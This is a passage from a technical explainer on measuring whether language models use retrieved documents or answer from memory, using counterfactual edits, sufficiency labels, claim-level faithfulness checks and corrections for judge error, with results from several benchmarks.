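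Xia tested five open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. On synthetic documents, they recovered less when the evidence was buried in a long input than when they received it alone. But on questions that require combining facts from several passages, the full context gave better results than a shorter input made up of the passages his search software picked. The formula also doesn't help with facts the model can already supply without a document. If the model scores 100% both closed-book and with the passage alone, the denominator is zero, and only a counterfactual document can show whether the model uses its context.

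### From the pattern of answers to the error

The table below applies when the document has the final say. "Right" closed-book means right in at least nine of ten phrasings.

| Closed-book | Sufficient document | Further evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never right | Right | Wrong guess with the passage removed | Missing knowledge, which the document supplies |
| Never right, one settled wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Same answer with the passage removed | Ignored context, probably answered from memory |
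| Never right | New wrong answer | None needed | Ignored context, probably misread |
| Right | Right | Remembered answer with the counterfactual document | Ignored context that the ordinary test missed |
| Right | Right | Altered answer with the counterfactual document | No error found |
| Right | Wrong | None needed | Ignored context, although the model had the fact |
| Any | Abstains | None needed | Ignored context, counted separately |
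| Right in only some phrasings | Right | Wrong guess with the passage removed | Undetermined: the model may know the fact or have guessed it |
| Any | Any | Labellers disagree about sufficiency | Undetermined |

A model might also answer the counterfactual question with a period other than 60 or 45 days. That is an ignored-context error, but its cause is undetermined. Yes-or-no questions work poorly for this test because a model that misreads the document will give the other answer, which may happen to be the one it remembers.

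Each model needs its own table because one model may know Firm C's refund period while another doesn't. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorts questions into known and unknown separately for each model. Closed-book rankings also don't predict rankings with a document. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that ask for lists of facts, Gemma 4 31B did worse closed-book than GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but better than both once the models had the source Wikipedia page.

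Some evaluators use a simpler table with four cases. *IRB* (2026), an automatically generated factuality benchmark, sorts cases by whether the model answered correctly closed-book and whether the search software found the right text. It labels a case "redundant" when both succeeded. These labels describe what information the model had available, but not what it used.

The benchmark's results support testing removed passages and irrelevant documents separately. On questions with a false premise, models that could spot the mistake closed-book often tried to answer anyway when given accurate retrieved text. Obviously irrelevant text did less harm, apparently because the models ignored it. Similarly, a model asked about refunds may be more likely to guess when given a policy with the refund paragraph removed than when given a page on parking.

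### Deciding whether a document is sufficient

An error can be labelled as ignored context only if the document is sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. The labeller doesn't need a reference answer. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so the definition works for tests with counterfactual documents. Firm C's altered policy, for example, is sufficient for the answer "45 days".

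Their definition also counts a context as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Readers may combine facts but may not assume a missing one. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born unless the text adds that all her children were born there too. A context that supports several answers is sufficient only if it shows which answer belongs to which reading of the question. A policy that gives 14 days for online purchases and 30 for shop purchases would be sufficient, even if the customer doesn't say where she bought the jacket. An evaluator should still reword that question, because "30 days" would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

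To test automatic labelling, Joren and colleagues had people label the contexts in 115 question-context pairs as sufficient or insufficient, without seeing the reference answers. They deliberately included hard cases, such as contexts that name the right person but don't answer the question. The table compares five methods. Precision is the share of "sufficient" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method found.

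| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, which checks if the context implies the answer | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Search for the answer's wording | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

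The best method prompts the rater to list the questions it must settle, including any hidden assumptions, and to answer them before choosing a label. TRUE-NLI has low recall partly because it checks for one particular answer, while a context can be sufficient for a different one. The FLAMe prompt in the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone copying it should check it first.

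An accuracy of 93% on 115 items (107 correct labels) is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 87% to 96%. Accuracy may also be lower on other material. In *SkillPager* (2026), a system that selects parts of long instruction documents, an automatic sufficiency judge agreed with people on 82% of 96 pairs, with a kappa of 0.65. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The judge voted three times on each pair, but even its unanimous votes matched people only 85% of the time, so repeated voting does not replace a human check.

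Searching a context for the answer's wording is easy and often works, but it lets through some insufficient contexts. Setiawan read 200 contexts containing the reference answer. He judged 88% sufficient and 4% insufficient, and called the rest borderline because the answer was easy to miss. In the insufficient ones, the answer's words appeared without answering the question, or the passages contradicted the reference answer. For example, a search for "14 days" would match a policy that promises delivery within 14 days.

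With human labels for sufficiency, Joren and colleagues could separate failures that overall accuracy combines:

| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |

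With sufficient context, Claude and Gemini had almost the same accuracy, but when they didn't answer correctly, Claude mostly abstained and Gemini mostly gave wrong answers. The models date from 2024, and 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient contexts are too few to rank them. In a larger analysis, the researchers traced some apparent errors to reference answers that conflicted with the supplied text.

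In that analysis, which used three standard question sets and the automatic rater, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. They also found some that came from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, contexts that supplied only the part the model was missing, or mistakes by the rater. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the context was sufficient.

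The rater can also use its own memory. If it has memorized that Firm C allows 60 days, it may call a policy sufficient even when the policy no longer states the period. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) deals with this by discarding every question that GPT-4o can answer without context. That works for testing raters, but an evaluation of ignored context needs well-known facts, because those compete with the document. A better check here is to have the rater quote the deciding sentence, and to include some contexts about well-known facts with that sentence removed. A rater that still calls those contexts sufficient is probably filling the gap from memory.

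### Removing a passage may not remove the answer

The fourth condition needs the most careful labelling. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested the common shortcut of treating a context as insufficient if it contains none of the documents that the dataset's builders marked as relevant. They took 858 questions from multi-turn conversations, retrieved five documents for each with four search methods, and had a language model judge whether the documents supported the reference answer.

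Among contexts without a marked document, the judge found the answer in 28% of those retrieved by the weakest search method and 72% of those retrieved by the strongest. Better search finds more copies, neighbouring passages and related pages that nobody marked. The shortcut would penalize a model for answering correctly from these documents and reward it for abstaining.

The judge might have rated too many contexts as sufficient, so the researchers ran two further checks. With three of the search methods, they gave the supposedly insufficient contexts to Qwen3-4B. It answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when the judge had found the answer in the context, and 23% to 30% when it hadn't. Without documents, it answered 1% of the questions in the first group correctly. The researchers also paired each question with documents from a different conversation, where the answer should be absent.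 One large judge rated none of these 858 contexts sufficient and the other rated 4% sufficient, but four small judges accepted between 7% and 31%.

An evaluator who deletes Firm C's refund paragraph should label the remaining text again, because the refund period may also appear in an FAQ. Running the mismatched-document test first will show whether the judge is strict enough to relabel the text.

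### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the refund periods of 1,000 firms. It gets 550 right closed-book and is wrong in all ten phrasings on the other 450. To keep the arithmetic simple, no question falls between these groups. With each firm's real policy in the context, the results are:

| Answer with the real policy | 550 right closed-book | 450 wrong closed-book |
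|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 350 |
| Repeats its old closed-book answer | 0 | 70 |
| New wrong answer | 0 | 20 |
| Abstains | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary test would show 90% accuracy. The paired results show that the model lacked the right answer to 450 questions and that the policies supplied it for 350 of them. The other 100 are ignored-context errors because each policy was sufficient to answer the question. In 70 of these, the model probably answered from memory, as it did at Firm A. It probably misread the policy in the 20 new errors, and it failed to use the policy in the 10 abstentions.

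The model answered all 550 known questions correctly, but it would have done so even without reading the policies. So the evaluator changes the period in each of those policies and asks again. The model now gives the altered period 484 times and the remembered one 66 times, which means it ignored the document in 12% of cases.

Customers wouldn't see these 66 errors today, because the real policies match the model's memory, but they may see similar ones when policies change. If 100 of the 550 firms introduce new refund periods, and the real changes resemble the test's edits, the assistant will give the old period to customers of about 12 of those firms. Another model with the same 90% accuracy might answer from memory on only 11 of the 550 altered policies, or 2%, and would be the safer choice for this job.

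The evaluator should not add the 66 to the 100 earlier errors, since they come from different documents. The 70 repeated answers are 16% of the 450 questions the model got wrong closed-book, but a model can only repeat an answer from memory if it has a settled one. If it gave the same wrong period in most phrasings of 280 of those questions, and scattered guesses for the rest, the relevant rate is 70 of 280, or 25%, which is twice the rate for facts it remembered correctly.

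### Real documents against invented ones

Changing one fact in a document creates a conflict with the model's memory, while replacing every name and number leaves the model with little relevant memory to help or interfere. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) compares real documents with invented ones. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each (1,200 in all). Each article has ten fictitious versions with new people, places, dates and quantities, and the questions and answers are changed to match. A model drafted the material and 15 people reviewed it. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction, and the whole job took about 200 hours.

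They tested nine models. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, every model did worse on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any single kind of question was 15.7 points, when OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had to draw inferences that weren't mainly about numbers or dates. The last column below gives the share of failed fictitious reasoning questions on which the model repeated the answer from the real article:

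| Model | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, fictitious | Gap in points | Failures repeating the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |

A small gap doesn't mean a model is accurate. Llama has the smallest gap of these four models but gets far more questions wrong than Claude. Claude's gap is large relative to its low starting error rate, which rises by nearly 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

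Across all nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures repeated the real answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. This is good evidence about fictitious documents, but weaker evidence about documents that contradict what a model knows, because a question about an invented subject gives the model little reason to recall the real one. For example, a model asked about the refund period at a firm that doesn't exist is unlikely to answer with Firm C's 60 days instead of the period in the supplied policy.

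In a further experiment that comes closer to testing for ignored context, the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, so that familiar subjects appeared alongside altered facts. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered when they replaced everything. They attribute the dip to conflict with the model's memory, which fits the pattern, but half-changed documents may also be harder to follow for other reasons.

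An evaluator can use invented documents to measure how well a model reads without help from memory, but shouldn't report the gap as an ignored-context rate. Measuring that rate requires real subjects with altered facts.

### Higher accuracy with less use of the document

Xu and colleagues altered facts about real subjects in this way and found that training can improve a model's ordinary accuracy while making it worse at following its document. They studied on-policy distillation, where a small student model writes its own answers and learns to match the next-token probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to them. Their main test used QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher had 30 billion parameters.

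For each suitable question, they changed one fact in the paper so that the correct answer changed. They call it evidence bypass when a model answers the original version correctly and then gives the same answer to the altered version.

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Right on a paraphrased version | 48.7% | 51.9% |
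| Right on the altered paper | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Bypass, among questions right on the original | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Abstained when the evidence was deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% |

A developer who measured only accuracy on the original papers would choose the distilled model, even though it was now more likely to ignore a changed fact and less likely to indicate that evidence was missing. Accuracy rose almost as much on the paraphrased papers as on the originals, so a general weakness with edited text doesn't explain the drop on altered papers. On PeerQA, a second set of questions about papers, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the originals and fell by 2.6 on the altered versions.

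The two bypass rates cover different sets of questions, since each includes only those the model first answered correctly. But bypass also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% to about 19%, so the change in denominator can't explain the increase.

The increase was larger on questions where the student already strongly preferred the original answer. Xu and colleagues ranked the questions by this preference, measured closed-book before distillation. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. A test made up mostly of obscure facts would have missed much of this increase.

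Training on pairs of documents that support different answers partly reversed the effect. With an added objective that favours each document's own answer, bypass fell to 25.9% and accuracy on altered papers rose to 42.7%, still below the 51.9% on the originals. Without that objective, the paired documents lowered bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on altered papers was only 38.5%. The student had learned to drop the old answer more often without getting the new one right, so an evaluation should report both bypass and accuracy. The students had only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

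### How the comparison can go wrong

If an edit is implausible, a model may reject the document for a good reason. A refund period of 9,000 days looks like a misprint, and recent models flag implausible documents much more often than plausible ones. Tighidet and colleagues draw new numbers from a limited range around the old ones, keep dates in order, and make sure parts still add up to their totals. Xu and colleagues replace each fact with another of the same type, such as one method name with another. For refund periods, 45 days is a reasonable substitute for 60. People who haven't seen the originals can check for odd edits by trying to pick the altered policies out of a mixed set.

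The opposite problem is an edit that leaves the old answer in place. Suppose an evaluator changes "60 days" to "45 days" but overlooks a later example in which a customer buys a coat on 1 March and returns it on 30 April. The document now contradicts itself, so it isn't sufficient, and a model that answers 60 days hasn't necessarily ignored it. Xu and colleagues first collect every sentence that depends on the fact, then change them together. Software checks that nothing still supports the old answer, and a person reviews each test pair before any model sees it. If a pair turns out to be ambiguous after testing has started, they discard it instead of repairing it, so they can't adjust the test to suit the results.

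If the altered policies and their expected answers are online and a developer trains on them, a model may give the altered answer because it has memorized the test. Making new edits for each evaluation reduces this risk, and MemoReason's templates can produce them automatically. It does no harm if the model has read the original facts, such as Firm C's 60 days, since the counterfactual condition needs facts that the model remembers. Training data can also distort the results if an invented name belongs to a real person or place, so MemoReason searches Wikipedia and the web to make sure that none does.

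Differences in length can be mistaken for effects of content. Deleting the refund section shortens a policy, and an irrelevant document may be longer than the original, so an answer could change because the amount of text changed. The evaluator can replace the deleted passage with neutral text of the same length, and keep the deciding passage in the same position in the original and altered versions. In Xu and colleagues' irrelevant condition, the inserted paragraphs come from another paper and match the original in length, section type and broad topic.

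When testing a model without documents, an evaluator can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about the refund policies of 100 firms and guesses at random among the five periods they use. If asked once about each firm, it will get about 20 right, and the evaluator will treat those facts as known. If the guesses were independent, asking each question ten times and requiring nine right answers would remove nearly all of these cases. But a model that almost always guesses "30 days" will still seem to know the policy of every firm that allows 30 days. The evaluator can find this default guess by asking about invented firms, then leave out real firms whose refund period matches it.

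Answers can also vary between conditions by chance. Asking each question with a paraphrased policy that states the same facts shows how often this happens. If 3% of answers change between the original and the paraphrase, a 3% change with an irrelevant document is no evidence that the document had any effect.

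## Scoring whether the context supports the answer

Software can easily compare answers across conditions when each answer is a single figure, such as 45 or 60 days. But most assistants write longer replies, which can state the policy correctly in one sentence and contradict it in the next. To score such a reply, the evaluator has to check each claim against the context.

Suppose Firm A's policy reads, "Customers may claim a refund within 14 days of delivery. They must show a receipt." The model replies, "You have 30 days to claim a refund, and you'll need your receipt. The money will reach you within a week." The check has four steps:

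1. Split the reply into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. Here they are that the period is 30 days, that the customer needs a receipt, and that the money arrives within a week.
2. Find the passage that bears on each claim. The policy has one for the period and one for the receipt, but none for the payment.
3. Label each claim. The first is contradicted, the second supported, and the third not mentioned.
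4. Combine the labels into a score.

Splitting an answer into claims helps because answers are often partly right. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reviewed 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, an older open model that had to cite the passages it was given. The cited evidence fully supported 44% of the answers and only partly supported 25%, which made partial support the most common fault. But a careless split can create errors. If the policy allows late refunds for faulty goods and the split drops "faulty", a supported claim becomes a contradicted one.

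The second step fails when the search misses the right passage, because a true claim then looks unsupported. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard*, a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. They criticize an earlier checker, SAFE, for using only the snippets that a search engine returns, because it can miss a sentence deeper in the page. Their own judge fetches full web pages and PDFs, searches up to five times per claim, and keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. If the context is a two-page refund policy, an evaluator can skip the search and give the judge the whole document.

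The fourth step can change the result more than the others. Only one of the three claims in Firm A's reply is supported, so the reply scores 33% if the score is the share of supported claims, and zero if any unsupported claim fails the whole reply. Long replies fail more often under the second rule. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, a one-claim reply fails 3% of the time and a ten-claim reply 26% of the time. Under the first rule, a long reply can score well despite a serious error, since nine supported claims about opening hours would lift a reply with the wrong refund period to 90%. To separate the two errors, the evaluator should give the claim that answers the question its own score and report the remaining claims alongside it.

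A label alone doesn't identify the error. "30 days" is an ignored-context error because the policy had enough information to answer the question and contradicts that answer. The policy doesn't say how long payment takes, so "within a week" is a missing-knowledge error if the money takes a month. If the money arrives within a week, the claim is true but unfaithful to the policy.

### RAGTruth's labelled spans

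In RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024), annotators marked the exact spans of text that conflicted with the source or had no support in it. In Firm A's reply, they would mark "30 days" as a conflict and "within a week" as unsupported.

Marked spans show where each error is and what kind it is, but researchers often reduce them to one label per response. When Agnimo and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on RAGTruth, they counted a response as an error if it had at least one marked span. Under this rule, a long summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

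RAGTruth's labels also apply only to the responses in the dataset, which came from six models that are now old. A new model will write different, unlabeled responses, so scoring it requires a judge or new annotation. RAGTruth is still useful for testing a judge, because an evaluator can compare the judge's labels with the annotators'. Span labels can't mark information that a response left out.

### Supported replies that omit the answer

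Suppose a customer asks how long she has to claim a refund, and the model has been given the refund policy, which states the deadline. The model replies, "You can claim a refund if you have your receipt." The policy supports the whole reply, so the reply gets a perfect support score, but it doesn't answer her question. This is an ignored-context error that a support check can't detect.

For any question with a required fact, the evaluator should write that fact down before testing and check separately that the reply contains it. With the 14-day policy supplied, the two checks give these results:

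| Reply | Support check | Completeness check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days, with a receipt" | Passes | Passes | Correct |
| "You need a receipt" | Passes | Fails | Ignored context, by omission |
| "14 days, and the money arrives within a week" | One claim not mentioned | Passes | Right answer with an unsupported addition |
| "30 days, with a receipt" | One claim contradicted | Fails | Ignored context |
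| "I don't know" | No claims to check | Fails | Ignored context, counted separately as an abstention |

Open questions have no single required fact, so some benchmarks set a quota of supported claims instead. HalluLens's LongWiki task, as Agnimo and colleagues ran it, uses a quota of 32. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims with support) and recall (the number of supported claims divided by 32):

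F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a quota of 32 supported claims, a reply with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125, so it scores 0.22. A reply with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, scores 0.89. The quota penalizes short, safe replies, but the score doesn't measure whether the supported claims are the ones the reader needed.

Fan and colleagues also try to stop models from improving their scores merely by writing fewer claims. They sample five claims from each response, which makes the number of judged claims similar across models. This doesn't measure omissions, though, and a model that made five vague but supported claims would still get a perfect score.

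### Real sources that don't support the claim

HalluHard prompts the model to cite a source for each factual claim. For the law, research and medicine questions, its judge checks whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation, which Fan and colleagues call reference grounding, and whether it supports what the model attributes to it, which they call content grounding. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but adds that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time.

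The table shows the share of claims that failed when models answered research questions. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate. If both published rates cover the same claims, this difference is the share of claims with a sound reference but unsupported content.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Sound reference, unsupported content |
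|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search removed most of the bad references from both models. It also cut Claude's content errors by almost two thirds, but they remained four times as common as its reference errors. GPT-5.2's content errors fell by 22 points, nearly all from claims whose references had been bad. The share of its claims that cited a sound source for something the source doesn't support hardly changed. A check that only confirmed that sources exist would have missed these errors.

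Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from a search link. This probably explains part of the gap between the two models.

HalluHard's judge fetches the sources itself, so its labels don't show whether a content error comes from ignored context or missing knowledge. If the model had the full paper in its context and misreported it, it ignored or misread sufficient context. If it had only the abstract and guessed the rest, the context wasn't sufficient and the error is one of missing knowledge. To separate these cases, an evaluator has to save the text that the model retrieved and check the claim against both that text and the full source.

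In a conversation, earlier turns are part of the context, so a careless judge could also accept a false claim because the model had already made it. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared in its later ones. The scoring guide should state that the model's own earlier replies don't count as evidence.

The results are dated, since developers have replaced the models in the table. The summary on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with search, as the strongest configurations, with a hallucination rate of about 30%. That fits Claude's average of 30.2% across the paper's four subjects, but GPT-5.2 averaged 38.2%.

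### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong passage. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,897 questions about PDF documents, which were shown as page images and averaged about 41 pages. The models had to draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure supporting each part of an answer. The researchers hid one element at a time from a strong model and counted an element as crucial if the model could no longer answer without it.

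The main measure, strict attributed accuracy, counts an answer only if a judge grades it at least 4 out of 5 and its citation passes. The citation passes if the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements or if the judge rates the cited evidence at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Gemini 3.1 Pro met both requirements on 76.0% of the questions, GPT-5.4 on 59.0%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on 22.5%.

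GPT-5.4 also had an answer score of 87.1. This is an average grade rescaled to 100, not a share of correct answers, so the 28-point gap between it and 59.0 isn't the percentage of answers that were right with wrong evidence. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which builds on CiteVQA, uses a clearer measure, the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and cites appropriate evidence for 60 of those, the rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

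Ma and colleagues found that imprecisely drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5% of the failures, while citations to the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52%. The rest were wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%.

A wrong citation doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. Ma and colleagues had already discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without any document, so that model probably didn't rely on memory. It may have found the answer in the right table and then cited another one. A right citation is also weak evidence that the model used the passage, since the model could recall "60 days" and then find the matching line in Firm C's policy. The counterfactual policy is a better test of whether the model used the passage.

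The scores also depend on the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, which was one of the models under test. GPT-5.4's boxes matched only 31% of the crucial elements on average, too few to fully account for its 59.0% score, so some of the credit must have come from the judge's relevance grades.

### People, entailment classifiers and language-model judges

Human annotation is the usual standard for judging the other methods, but it is slow and imperfect. Fan and colleagues recruited two postgraduates to check just over 120 claims from ten research answers. The work took about ten hours, largely because the annotators had to understand the papers first. The two agreed on 93.5% of the reference labels and 92.5% of the content labels.

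An entailment classifier, such as AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023), is a smaller model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. The evaluator gives the classifier the policy and a claim, and treats the claim as supported if the score is above a chosen cut-off. The order of the texts matters because "Refunds within 14 days with a receipt" supports "the shop gives refunds", but the second doesn't support the first. Classifiers can check thousands of claims with little compute, but they may do badly on text unlike their training data.

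A language-model judge receives the context, the claim and written instructions. It can follow a detailed scoring guide and quote the sentence it relied on. But like a model that rates sufficiency, it may use its own memory and accept "30 days" even though Firm A's document doesn't support it. Testing the judge on altered policies with known labels will show whether it does this.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic metrics with human labels on dialogues and questions with source texts. The table shows five of them. Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue. UniEval, another trained evaluator, provides a consistency score. K-BertScore measures how similar the answer's meaning is to the source. Q² generates questions from the answer and checks whether answering them from the source gives the same replies.

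| Data | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | UniEval consistency | K-BertScore | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU (dialogue) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Begin TC (dialogue) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Begin WoW (dialogue) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval (dialogue) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval (questions) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

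The first two columns are weighted F1 scores, for which chance is 0.50 to 0.56. The other three are areas under a precision–recall curve, for which Kulkarni and colleagues give chance as 0.50, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Critic beat GPT-4 on two of the three Begin sets but scored at about chance on both HaluEval sets. K-BertScore did well on HaluEval's questions but worse than chance on Begin WoW. Only GPT-4 and Q² beat chance on every set, though Q² did so narrowly on two of them and GPT-4 scored just 0.66 on HaluEval's questions.

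The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. On the Begin data, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's labels. On two of the Begin sets, UniEval and K-BertScore labelled every response a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinations, so the two metrics appeared to agree with the better ones. Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of success a mirage. If 80% of the responses in a test are hallucinations, a metric that labels every response a hallucination is right 80% of the time.

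Refusals also made the metrics disagree. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores from K-BertScore but higher ones from Critic and GPT-4. Metrics can therefore rank models in opposite orders, which is another reason to separate out refusals first.

This study didn't test AlignScore, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the numbers don't show how well AlignScore or a current judge would do. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe a public ranking that the company Vectara has run since 2023 with its own trained detector, HHEM. They say the limitations of current detectors prompted further work on measuring faithfulness.

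The HalluHard study offers a more recent comparison of three judges, using the labels that its two annotators settled on together:

| Judge | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge, using GPT-5-mini | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. The comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers in one subject, so the three-point differences between judges could be due to chance. The gap between references and content is larger and appears for all three judges.

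### Correcting a rate for judge error

An evaluator can correct for a judge's mistakes if two properties of the judge are known. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of error-free answers that it leaves unflagged. If r is the true error rate, the share of answers it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for r gives

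r = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 8% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.77, or 6.5%. Of 1,000 answers, about 65 would contain errors. The judge would catch 52 of these, miss 13 and wrongly flag 28 others, for a total of 80 flags.

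When errors are rare, small changes in specificity matter most, because they apply to the large majority of answers that are fine:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when 8% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 7.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 8.9% |

The formula gives a negative rate if the judge flags fewer answers than its false alarms alone should produce. The specificity estimate is then probably too low for these answers, and the evaluator should label more of them. If the judge flags every answer, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no result.

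The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which can't be determined from its overall agreement with people. If 30% of the claims in a validation sample are errors and the judge agrees with people on 88% of the claims, its sensitivity could be 0.80 with a specificity of about 0.91, or 0.95 with a specificity of 0.85. A flagged rate of 29.5% would then correct to about 29% in the first case and 18% in the second. Reporting only agreement, as HalluHard's comparison does, doesn't show which correction is right.

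### Drawing the hand-labelled sample

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people label some of the answers it has labelled. A simple random sample is easy to analyse but contains few errors. At a true error rate of 6.5%, 300 answers would include about 20 errors, and a judge that caught 16 of them could have a true sensitivity from roughly 58% to 92%.

It is usually more efficient to draw random samples from the flagged and the unflagged answers separately. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 10,000 answers, and people label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They find 130 real errors among the flagged answers and 3 among the unflagged. The evaluator must then scale the counts back up, because the sample covers a quarter of the flagged answers but only one in 46 of the unflagged:

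| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 9,200 |
| Labelled by people | 200 | 200 |
| Real errors found | 130 | 3 |
| Multiply by | 4 | 46 |
| Estimated real errors | 520 | 138 |

The estimated total is 658 errors, or 6.6% of answers, so the sensitivity is 520 ÷ 658, or 79%. Without the scaling, it would wrongly come out as 130 ÷ 133, or 98%. The specificity is 97%, because 280 of the 9,342 error-free answers were flagged.

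The estimate of missed errors is uncertain because it rests on only 3 errors found among the unflagged answers. The true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 400, so extra labelling should go to the unflagged group. Errors are easier to find among flagged answers, but labelling only those can't show how many the judge misses.

The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, and the sample shouldn't include answers that the evaluator used to write the judge's instructions. The sample should cover the conditions, subjects and models in the evaluation. Claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together, so 120 claims from ten answers provide less information than 120 from 120 answers. For a new model, the evaluator can reuse the sensitivity and specificity only if the judge does equally well on the new model's answers, which a small new sample can check.

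### A separate correction for each error

A judge may be good at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another, as all three judges were with references and content. Suppose a judge catches 95% of answers that contradict their document but only 60% of guesses made when the document lacks the answer. For simplicity, assume it has no false positives. Two models each make 80 errors in 1,000 answers.

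| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored-context errors | 60 | 20 |
| Missing-knowledge errors | 20 | 60 |
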